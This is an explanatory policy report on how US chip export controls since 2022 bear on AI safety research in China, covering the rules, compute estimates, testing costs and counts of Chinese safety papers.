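# How chip export controls affect AI safety research and safety dialogue in China

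## What do the chip controls restrict, and what counts as AI safety work in China?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the machines that make them. Successive administrations have justified the controls on national security grounds, saying they want to keep Chinese companies, and through them the Chinese military, from building the most capable AI systems. Over the same period, Chinese universities, companies and state institutes have taken up AI safety research, and the two governments have started to discuss AI dangers that would affect both countries. Scholars and officials disagree about whether the chip controls have held back that research and those talks. The question is hard to settle partly because the controls have changed almost every year and restricted chips have kept reaching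 China, and partly because "safety" covers more in Chinese policy than it usually does in English.

### Why AI needs advanced chips

Compute is the computing power that trains, runs and tests AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text, measures how badly the model predicts the next fragment of a word, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per fragment. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One Nvidia H200, a powerful chip from 2024, would need more than 400 years to perform them at realistic efficiency. Ten thousand H200s would need under three weeks, provided they can exchange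 results quickly enough to work as one machine. The speed of a chip's memory and of its links to other chips therefore matters almost as much as its arithmetic speed.

Developers need compute for large training runs, for the many small experiments that precede them, and for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Feith's (2026) main argument for controls, in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, was that whoever has more compute can train larger models, try more ideas and serve more customers.

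The supply of advanced chips depends on a handful of companies. Nvidia designs the leading chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them with equipment from very few countries. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the United States, Europe and Japan accounted for 89 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment in 2024. When those governments enforce a rule together, buyers have few other suppliers.

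### The rules since October 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued the first package of chip controls on 7 October 2022. It required a licence to send China any chip that was both very fast at arithmetic and very fast at exchanging data with other chips. This covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, the standard chips for training AI models at the time. The package also restricted chipmaking tools. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay hostile to the policy, argues that this pulled Japan and the Netherlands into the US-China contest against their will.

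Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the arithmetic speed but had slower links between chips. In October 2023 BIS restricted these chips too, by dropping link speed from the test and judging chips on total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. BIS also began to require licences for chip exports to companies headquartered in China, wherever their data centres were. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* dates that requirement to November 2023 and reports that BIS restated it in May 2026. Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory, which made it better suited to inference than to training.

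In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to more kinds of chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. A month later the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration declined to enforce.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by requiring a licence, but in July it said it would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 as only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the much stronger H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law by replacing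 a presumption of denial for the H200 and its equivalents with case-by-case review. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), an article in The Computer & Internet Lawyer, the chips would have to enter the United States for laboratory tests on their way to China, and would incur a 25 percent tariff on entry.

All these rules dealt with chips that change hands, so a Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS repeated the view in 2014, long before companies rented thousands of chips to train chatbots.

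The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule on 16 November 2026 that narrows the gap without ending remote access. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. (The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", following an executive order that changed the term.) Data centres that already serve such customers at that scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion,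 but exempts sales to US-owned buyers if the seller reports them. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million points of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several that operate as a unit. An H200 scores about 15,800 points, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. That is far more than a university group normally has, but small compared with the clusters used to train frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their day. The only exemption in the rule's summary is for commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users. BIS justifies the rule by citing the military and intelligence uses of advanced models, including weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage.

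### What an Entity List designation adds

The chip controls depend on how powerful a chip is and where it, or its computing power, will end up, so they apply to a hospital in Shanghai in much the same way as to a missile institute. The Entity List, by contrast, is the Commerce Department's list of specific organisations that may not receive controlled US goods and technology without a licence. For many of them, the licence requirement covers almost everything of US origin.

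A Chinese university needs a licence to import an H100 whether or not it is on the list. An unlisted university can freely buy an ordinary American laboratory instrument or a licensed software package, but a listed university's supplier may have to apply to BIS first, and will often prefer not to sell at all. Listing can also restrict goods made outside the United States. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes how BIS, alongside a chip rule, listed 13 Chinese entities that develop advanced chips, requiring foreign foundries to get a US licence before delivering to them.

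The two instruments affect safety research differently. A chip rule can make an experiment slower or more expensive, while a listing can make a foreign colleague's legal department nervous about joint work on published research, even where the law does not restrict it. Some of the listed organisations do AI safety work, and a study that groups both instruments as "export controls" will not be able to tell whether researchers lack chips or partners.

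### Beijing's own limits

American export controls are at best a partial explanation for China's chip shortage in 2026. The Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and has repeatedly stopped them from buying American chips that Washington was willing to let them buy.

Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025, citing security worries, and China later restricted imports of the H200 too. US officials approved the shipment of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million that suppliers had asked to send, according to licensing data in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. But a Commerce Department official told Congress in July that "very few" had shipped. That month, The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information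 says* (2026) relayed a report that Chinese companies would have to apply to their own government, stating how many chips they wanted and why, and that the total might stay below 200,000. When the first H200s arrived in August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its US-approved chips outside mainland China.

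By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story. It adds that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October at $2.4 billion, enough for only about 80,000 chips at around $30,000 each. Either much of the stock dates from other quarters, or it arrived through other channels, or the 600,000 estimate is too high. Even so, Chinese officials were clearly holding back chips that Chinese companies badly wanted. In late October an eight-chip H200 server was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times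 the price a year before, according to the same Reuters reporting.

In mid-November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, without saying why. So a Chinese researcher who could not get H200s in autumn 2026 may have been stopped by an American licence condition, a Chinese import refusal, Nvidia's own decision or the price. Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* says that Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups, have less capital than their American rivals, and that some would be short of compute even in a free market.

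### How much compute, and how far behind?

Nobody outside the Chinese government has a reliable count of China's AI compute, and the available figures measure different things. The starkest comes from Chris McGuire, a former US official, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* of December 2025. McGuire assumed that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, would make 800,000 of them in 2025, double the highest public estimate. He assumed it would make two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's chips would provide only 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The percentage falls even as Huawei makes more chips because Nvidia's chips improve faster and Nvidia makes more of them.

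The 2 percent is a forecast of one company's production. It leaves out much of China's compute, including imported Nvidia chips, older stock, rented capacity and smuggled chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that means roughly 750,000 to a million chips. This is about as many as McGuire's generous figure for Huawei's entire output in 2025, and most of the Nvidia chips are better. SemiAnalysis sells its data and does not publish all of it, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate. But if the true number is even half as large, Chinese laboratories are not relying on Huawei chips alone.

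Comparisons of individual chips differ because they cover different products. According to AI Frontiers, the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C. According to Feith, Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. The H200 is an older product, while Feith's figures concern newer ones that the United States has not agreed to sell. Commentators in China do not deny the shortfall at the top end. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes an industry analyst who expects the gap between the best models to last "quite some time" and names advanced lithography machines as the remaining bottleneck. The article also claims that domestic chips can already handle much of the work of running existing models.

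Estimates of the gap in model capability range from three to nine months. On 3 December 2026, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the researcher Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to place the best Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download, run and modify) about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI had found open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Brookings puts the gap at "several months or more". Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that it could reach nine months.

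These can all be true at once. A model can trail only slightly on popular benchmarks, which developers everywhere aim for, and trail further on a harder, narrower skill such as hacking. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that companies have not released. For safety research, the cybersecurity figure matters more because it concerns a capability that could do mass harm.

None of the estimates isolates the effect of the controls. Ahmed's headline lists three causes together: the controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and their software, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Distillation lets a developer with few chips benefit somewhat from another company's compute. A three-month gap might therefore reflect weak controls, or strong controls combined with extensive distillation.

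### Anquan

Most of what English-speaking specialists call AI safety is research on alignment or evaluation. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Evaluation is systematic testing for dangerous capabilities, unsafe behaviour or weak safeguards, such as testing whether a model can help a novice culture a pathogen or will deceive the people who oversee it. Much of this work concerns catastrophic risk, the risk of mass harm from AI. Such harm could come from someone misusing a model to make weapons or attack computer networks, or from a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system.

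Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In AI policy, the word covers product reliability, data protection, national security and, very often, control over what a model may output.

China's basic standard for chatbots shows how broadly "safety" can be understood. The national committee for cybersecurity standards published it in February 2024. Its title is translated as either "basic security requirements" or "basic safety requirements" for generative AI services, because the Chinese word anquan can mean both. The standard lists 31 risks, and the first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power or split the country. Developers must keep at least 2,000 test questions covering the listed risks, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. They must also check that the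 model refuses questions it should refuse. A model could meet these requirements without anyone testing whether it can help design a nerve agent. The standard mentions deception, self-replication and biological weapons as longer-term concerns for developers to watch, but it doesn't require comparable tests for them.

Anquan work includes more than censorship, and the skills overlap. Engineers use much the same technique to teach a model to decline questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests as to teach it to decline questions about nerve agents, so an engineer who gets good at the first has learned something about the second. However, a count of Chinese papers, standards or company teams with "anquan" in the name will mix research on catastrophic risk with content moderation and ordinary network security, and a rise in the count may come entirely from the last two.

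### Slowed, redirected or isolated

The controls could have affected Chinese safety work in three ways. They could have reduced or delayed it by denying researchers the compute they need for experiments. They could have redirected it towards questions that small models can answer, or drawn talent away from safety and into using scarce chips more efficiently. And they could have isolated it by cutting researchers off from foreign collaborators, tools and meetings, and by worsening the political climate for talks between the two governments. These effects can also offset one another. A laboratory short of chips might publish fewer experiments but release its models openly to win users, which gives safety researchers elsewhere more to study.

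Establishing any of these requires knowing what would have happened without the controls, which is unusually hard because of their timing. BIS issued the first rule on 7 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Interest in AI safety then rose almost everywhere, including in China. If Chinese researchers published five times as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2022, the count alone would not show whether the controls had no effect or prevented a tenfold rise.

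The controls also cover all of China, and countries outside them differ too much from China in wealth, language, politics and the size of their AI industry to be a good comparison. Comparisons within China are a little better, since some companies stockpiled Nvidia chips before the rules tightened and some universities never had any. But the well-supplied laboratories are also the rich and famous ones, which would have published more even without the extra chips.

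Each hypothesis also has a rival explanation. Slow work may come from a lack of funding or interest. Chinese regulators could have redirected researchers by demanding content tests, even without the chip controls. Isolation may result more from visa refusals, the pandemic, or Chinese rules on data and travel than from the controls. Because of smuggled chips, rented chips and the stock in Hong Kong, nobody can say how much compute the controls took away from China in a given year, let alone how much of the loss fell on safety researchers.

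## How could a chip shortage reach safety research?

Most safety experiments need very little compute by the standards of AI companies. A chip shortage would most directly harm the exceptions, which run a large model for a long time, repeat the run many times, or train a new model. It could also harm safety research indirectly by changing what a laboratory's managers and engineers spend their time on.

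### What safety work costs

The cheapest safety work is giving a finished model a fixed list of questions and scoring its answers. China's chatbot standard, for example, requires a bank of 2,000 test questions. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the answers would total two million tokens. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the price of output from Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive American model, as $75 per million tokens. At that price, the answers would cost $150.

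Bigger question sets take more money or computing time, though still not much. Stanford researchers released HELM, a general test suite, in 2022. Testing each model cost them between $85 and $10,926 when they paid a company for access, and took 540 to 4,200 chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) when they ran an open model themselves. Other researchers later cut HELM's compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Such cuts are less useful for safety testing, because removing 99 percent of the questions could miss a rare dangerous answer.

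Studying a model's internals means recording the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text, and working out what they represent. The researcher needs the model's weights (its trained parameters) and enough chip memory to hold them. A model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on one chip. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes even at half a byte each, so the researcher needs something like a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips to load them. Finding out when in training a trait appeared takes even more compute, because the researcher has to repeat the analysis on copies of the model saved during training. The research group EleutherAI published 154 such copies for each of the 16 models in its Pythia series, and testing all the copies of a small model can use more compute than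 training it did.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, on chosen examples or, in reinforcement learning, by rewarding good answers. Alignment researchers do a lot of this, mostly on small models. The experiments in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) took about 153 chip-hours on eight Nvidia A100s, or 19 hours on one server. They would cost less than $400 at $2.50 per chip-hour, the Hugging Face article's rate for the newer H100. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a study of safety training for reasoning models, needed only two H100s. A modest university group could afford either study, although both used restricted chips. The same experiments on a frontier model would cost far more, and results from small models may not carry over.

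Tests of agents, which work through a task in many steps using software tools, can get expensive because each attempt is long. In one test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models and nine sets of tasks.

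Running each task once is a poor measure of reliability. On one set of customer-service tasks, agents succeeded 60 percent of the time on a single try but only 25 percent of the time when they had to succeed eight times in a row. Repeating the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. In other cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget for an attempt raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before. Even at a limit of 50 million tokens, though, the average run cost only around $10.

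Training from scratch varies the most in how much compute it needs. A researcher might do it to test whether leaving text about dangerous pathogens out of the training data keeps a model from learning about them. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes roughly three days on a single H200. Training one with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 50,000 times as much compute. Some tests also require the model being tested to train models itself. PaperBench, in which an agent must replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 to run once on each model, and OpenAI made a cheaper version because many groups could not afford the full one.

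The order is rough, since a long agent test of a cheap model can cost less than a careful fine-tuning study. Chip controls are unlikely to stop a Chinese doctoral student from running a 153-hour experiment, but they could well stop the student from repeating it on a model a hundred times larger.

### Four channels

The simplest way a chip shortage could reach safety research is by reducing the total compute available. When a US rule takes a chip off the legal market, buyers turn to smuggled, rented or weaker chips. Computing time becomes more expensive, so a research grant buys fewer hours of it, and researchers use smaller models or run fewer experiments.

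Students reportedly already work this way. Lin Junyang, technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing summit in January 2026 that Alibaba released a model with only 1.8 billion parameters after a junior colleague argued for it. The colleague had said that many master's and doctoral students lacked the compute to experiment on the 7-billion version, and that a smaller one would help them graduate on time (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). Lin did not blame the controls, though, and students in most countries could have the same problem. Even in China, the controls are only one cause of the shortage, alongside tight capital and Beijing's own limits on imports.

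Safety researchers also have to compete for the compute their company has. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory whose chips can serve customers, improve the next model or make models safer, but only one at a time. Gan assumes a starting split of 50 percent for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety; no laboratory reported these figures. When chips run short, the manager who allocates them can see at once what happens if customers lose service, but may never see what was lost by not running a safety experiment.

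This pressure looks stronger in China. At the same summit, Lin said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into research, while at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute". Gan cites one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to things other than serving paying customers. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that the Beijing company Zhipu had so little spare capacity after releasing a model in December 2025 that it cut daily new sign-ups for its coding product to 20 percent of their previous number. A company that is turning customers away could use any chip its safety team gives up to serve them. It could use an extra Nvidia chip the same way, so looser controls might do little for the safety team. A laboratory can reserve compute for safety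 in advance, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it pledged to dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had then secured, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. None of this evidence shows how much compute any Chinese safety team asked for or was refused.

A shortage of Nvidia chips also takes up engineers' time. Most AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. To move a model to Huawei's Ascend chips, engineers have to replace the routines that use CUDA, check that the new ones give the same results, and get thousands of weaker chips to work together. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind and counted this adaptation work among the burdens of the controls. The engineers who can do this work are often the ones who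 could build a laboratory's testing systems.

This may affect safety teams sooner than the teams that train flagship models. Paul Triolo, a contributor to that report, expects Moonshot and Alibaba to keep their largest training runs on Nvidia chips for now, and to move inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to Huawei's first. Most safety experiments consist of those operations. A safety team might then have to port its own tools for recording a model's internals, which few other people need and Huawei has little commercial reason to support. This is an inference from Triolo's forecast, and porting may be less of a problem with Huawei's newest chips. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that these chips are more compatible with CUDA than earlier ones.

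The fourth channel is access to the strongest models. Some dangerous abilities appear only in the most capable systems. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in hacking skill in two closed American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. A Chinese researcher can't easily study such models even as a paying customer, because American companies block their services from China. According to *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026), China's Great Firewall blocks them as well.

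Chip controls cause neither block. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the export of some model weights, but Morrison Foerster notes that rescinding it removed that control. Chip controls affect safety research indirectly. A thorough evaluation needs saved copies of the model, records of its internal activity and details of its design, as Triolo points out, and usually only the developer has these. If Chinese developers have fewer chips and so build weaker models, the models that Chinese researchers can examine from the inside are weaker too. AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. But a researcher in London can't see inside GPT-5.5 either, and Chinese researchers are at no disadvantage with open-weight models, since the best ones are Chinese.

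### A budget of 100 units

How much safety testing a laboratory loses in a chip shortage depends on whether it reserves a fixed amount of compute for testing or a fixed share. For example, a hypothetical laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses 5 of them to run its safety test suite. Export controls then cut its total to 40.

| | Before | After, suite as a fixed cost | After, testing as a fixed share |
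|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Testing | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Testing as a share of the total | 5% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Left for everything else | 95 | 35 | 38 |

If the test suite uses a fixed amount of compute, the model gets the same scrutiny, but managers have a stronger reason to trim the suite. If testing gets a fixed share of the laboratory's compute, the laboratory has to choose what to drop. It could run each test twice instead of five times, which widens the margin of error by nearly 60 percent, or it could allow 60 percent fewer tokens per attempt. AISI's results suggest that the second choice would lower the model's measured success at dangerous tasks, so the model would look safer than it is.

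The real effect probably falls between the two columns, because a laboratory with less compute also tends to train a smaller model, which takes less compute to test. Under a common rule of thumb, the best size for a model grows with the square root of its training compute. With 40 percent of the compute, the model would be about 63 percent as large, and the same suite would use about 3.2 units, or 8 percent of the reduced compute budget.

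Records of chip-hours by team, before and after a change in supply, would show whether a laboratory gives safety testing a fixed amount of computing per release or a fixed share of its chips. The hours spent testing each release would stay level through a shortage if the amount is fixed, and would fall and recover with the supply of chips if the share is fixed. If a laboratory did almost no testing even when it had plenty of chips, something other than a shortage explains it, perhaps what regulators ask for.

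Companies rarely publish such records, but some of the information may appear in their technical reports. Developers sometimes state in a new model's report which tests they ran, how many attempts they allowed and how many tokens each attempt could use. Suppose the Chinese companies that received H200s in 2026 report more and longer attempts with their next models, and the companies that received none do not. That would be decent evidence that a lack of compute had limited testing, though the evidence would be weaker if a new testing rule was introduced in the same months.

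### Does scarcity make laboratories cut corners?

Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, spoke to developers and others in Chinese AI at the Shanghai conference. He reports that several of them thought US restrictions could undermine safety by leaving laboratories with fewer resources for testing and evaluation. Several also argued that laboratories short of resources are more likely to cut corners, so the US would let China have more compute if it really cared about safety.

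The speakers have an interest in saying so, since they want the controls lifted, and Graylin does not name them or say how many they were. He is not neutral either, since in the same month he and Rosenwasser argued in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. The claim may still be true, and his report does set out the case for the controls. Some of his findings also count against what the speakers told him. He found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. His ranking of what Chinese contacts wanted from Washington put removal from US sanctions and export-control lists first and access to the chipmaker TSMC second, and it did not include compute for testing.

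The low cost of testing relative to training makes the claim even harder to believe, at least for ordinary tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* roughly estimates that a very large American developer would spend $25 million on testing for catastrophic risks and $25 billion or more on training GPT-6, so testing would cost at most a thousandth as much as training. People at AI laboratories suggested that 1 percent was more realistic, because most of the cost comes from complexity, staff and delay.

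That ratio would be very different for a company that trains more cheaply. If a training run costs $50 million to $100 million, the range the Hugging Face article gives for frontier models, a $25 million testing programme would add 25 to 50 percent to that cost. Most of the $25 million would be spent on staff, however, and the controls do not make staff scarce. The compute itself is cheap. Running the agent leaderboard with eight repeats costs about $36,000 per model, less than 0.1 percent of the cost of a $50 million training run. Even if chips cost ten times as much in China, the share would still be below 1 percent.

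Evaluators who face no chip controls report the same shortage. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that testers in the United States were finding large security tests too expensive to run, sometimes got days instead of weeks with a new model, and had to share one connection with strict limits on use. Their problems come from a lack of money and the terms on which companies give them access. A Chinese evaluator who reports being short of compute may therefore be describing the expense of testing agents in any country, rather than an effect of export controls.

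The claim is more plausible where delay is the problem. An inexpensive test still occupies chips for days, and a company that can't buy more at a reasonable price has to take them from customers or from the next training run. Scarcity could also discourage safety work that needs more computing power, such as using reinforcement learning on a full-size model to find out what it could do if someone trained it to misbehave. But scarcity is a weak reason to skip the standard tests before a release.

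### Compute for safety work only

If scarcity does hurt safety research, the US government could in principle license compute only for that purpose. It already attaches conditions to chip sales. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters of the H200 must, besides the laboratory tests, certify that US supply is sufficient and set up customer checks and remote-access safeguards. The remote-access rule also exempts one purpose, commercial recommender systems. The Commerce Department is taking comments on that rule until 19 January 2027, so anyone can ask for a similar exemption for safety research.

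Shipping chips to China for safety work would be hard to police because the same H200 that researchers use to study a model's internals can also help train a military model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls it structurally very difficult to verify what chips in China are used for, since owners can redirect them after import and shell companies can hide who benefits.

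Renting out compute in a data centre abroad would give the United States more control. The chips would stay in the data centre, and the provider could identify the user, cap the hours and cut off access. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users. But this control depends on trustworthy providers, and Tang also reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

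Even an honest provider would struggle to identify safety research. Gan notes that a cloud company can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but cannot as easily tell safety research from capability research, and that genuine safety research can advance capability. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, and a simulated network built to test a model's hacking skills can also be used to improve them. A licence could allow customers to run models but not train them. That would permit questioning models, testing agents and most research on model internals, but exclude the fine-tuning studies that make up much of alignment research.

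Substitution would be harder to prevent than outright cheating. Suppose the laboratory with 40 units already uses 5 for testing, and Washington licenses it another 5 for testing alone. It can run its tests on the new units and move its own 5 to training. Every licensed chip would be used for safety work, as promised, but the laboratory would do no more safety work than before. The licence would increase testing only if the laboratory had been using fewer units for it than the licence requires, and outsiders couldn't tell without seeing its internal accounts. A developer would also have to let an American-licensed provider watch it test an unreleased model. Some Chinese companies already train abroad, so having the weights on foreign machines may not be the obstacle, but in July 2026 Beijing was reportedly considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models.

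Universities are an easier case because they need little computing power. A thousand studies the size of *Margin Dynamics* would take 153,000 chip-hours, which 18 A100s could supply in a year of continuous running. Even 18 H200s, which are much more powerful, would have only about 2 percent of the computing power at which the remote-access rule starts to require a licence. However, the threshold appears to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, so a provider with larger Chinese clients might have to turn away a small research group. Exempting university researchers who use less than a fixed number of chip-hours would solve that, and any computing power diverted on that scale would be of very little use to anyone training a frontier model.

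## Has China published less safety research since the controls began?

China's output of safety research has grown since the controls began. Chinese researchers published more than nine times as many papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026 as in a typical month of mid-2023. The controls may still have held back some research, because most safety experiments need so little compute that a chip shortage could prevent the compute-heavy ones and barely change the number of papers.

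### Concordia AI's count

The main figures come from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, briefs foreign think tanks and AI companies on Chinese work, and belongs to a Chinese AI safety standards group. It published its first report on AI safety in China, about 160 pages long, in October 2023, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. New editions followed in 2024, 2025 and 2026, along with a public database of papers.

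The second edition of Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives an average of 6 safety papers a month for the seven months from April 2023, and nearly 15 a month for the next six. According to Concordia AI's August 2025 op-ed, *China is taking AI safety seriously*, output had more than doubled in a year. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports the newest figures, around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, from the edition that Concordia AI released on 14 July 2026.

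The database held more than 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Roughly 130 of them came from the first 13 months, or about 10 a month, which leaves about 30 a month for the other 19.

| Period | Papers per month | Key research groups in that period's report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
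| April to October 2023 | 6 | 13, with a lower bar | Concordia AI |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | nearly 15 | 11 | Concordia AI |
| May 2024 to November 2025 | about 30, calculated from the database total | – | Concordia AI |
| June 2025 | about 36 | – | EconoTimes |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 | EconoTimes |

The last two rows each cover a single month, and monthly counts are noisy. Researchers rush to finish papers before conference deadlines, and even without deadlines, a month with an expected 50 papers would often have 43 or 57 by chance. Output probably rose between June 2025 and April 2026, but the increase could be much larger or much smaller than the 58 percent in the table.

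A bigger problem is that the series starts six months after BIS issued its first chip rule in October 2022, so there is no earlier level to compare with. The series does cover the October 2023 rule, and monthly output more than doubled in the six months after it. The rule is not a plausible cause of that increase. Many of the papers published that winter must have used experiments run before it took effect.

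### Which papers get in

Concordia AI collects published papers and preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review) that have a "substantial contribution" from Chinese authors. A guide in the database gives the details, but the examples in the 2024 report suggest that the phrase is interpreted broadly. One is a study of AI agents in science by an international team that included a professor from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The key research groups include Microsoft Research Asia, which is part of an American company, and a ByteDance team whose safety researchers worked in the United States. Those ByteDance researchers could use American data centres without an export licence, so their papers can't be used to detect a chip shortage in China.

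A paper also has to concern a large model or a model built for scientific research. Concordia chose this rule to keep the dataset clearly defined, and accepts that it excludes many safety papers on smaller models. The rule makes the dataset harder to use for studying chip controls. If a student loses access to a big server and repeats an experiment on a small model, the resulting paper might not be counted, even though the research is much the same. The rule could also exaggerate growth in safety research, because large models get cheaper to run each year and more researchers can write papers that qualify.

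The number of key groups is even harder to compare between years. In 2024 a group qualified if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, where senior researchers are usually listed, on at least three papers in the dataset. The October 2023 standard was much lower. Under the 2024 standard, Concordia dropped five of the original 13 groups for publishing too little, merged two at Tsinghua University and added four. If it still required three papers in 2026, part of the increase to 28 groups came simply from the growth in publishing, since a field that publishes four times as many papers will have more researchers with at least three.

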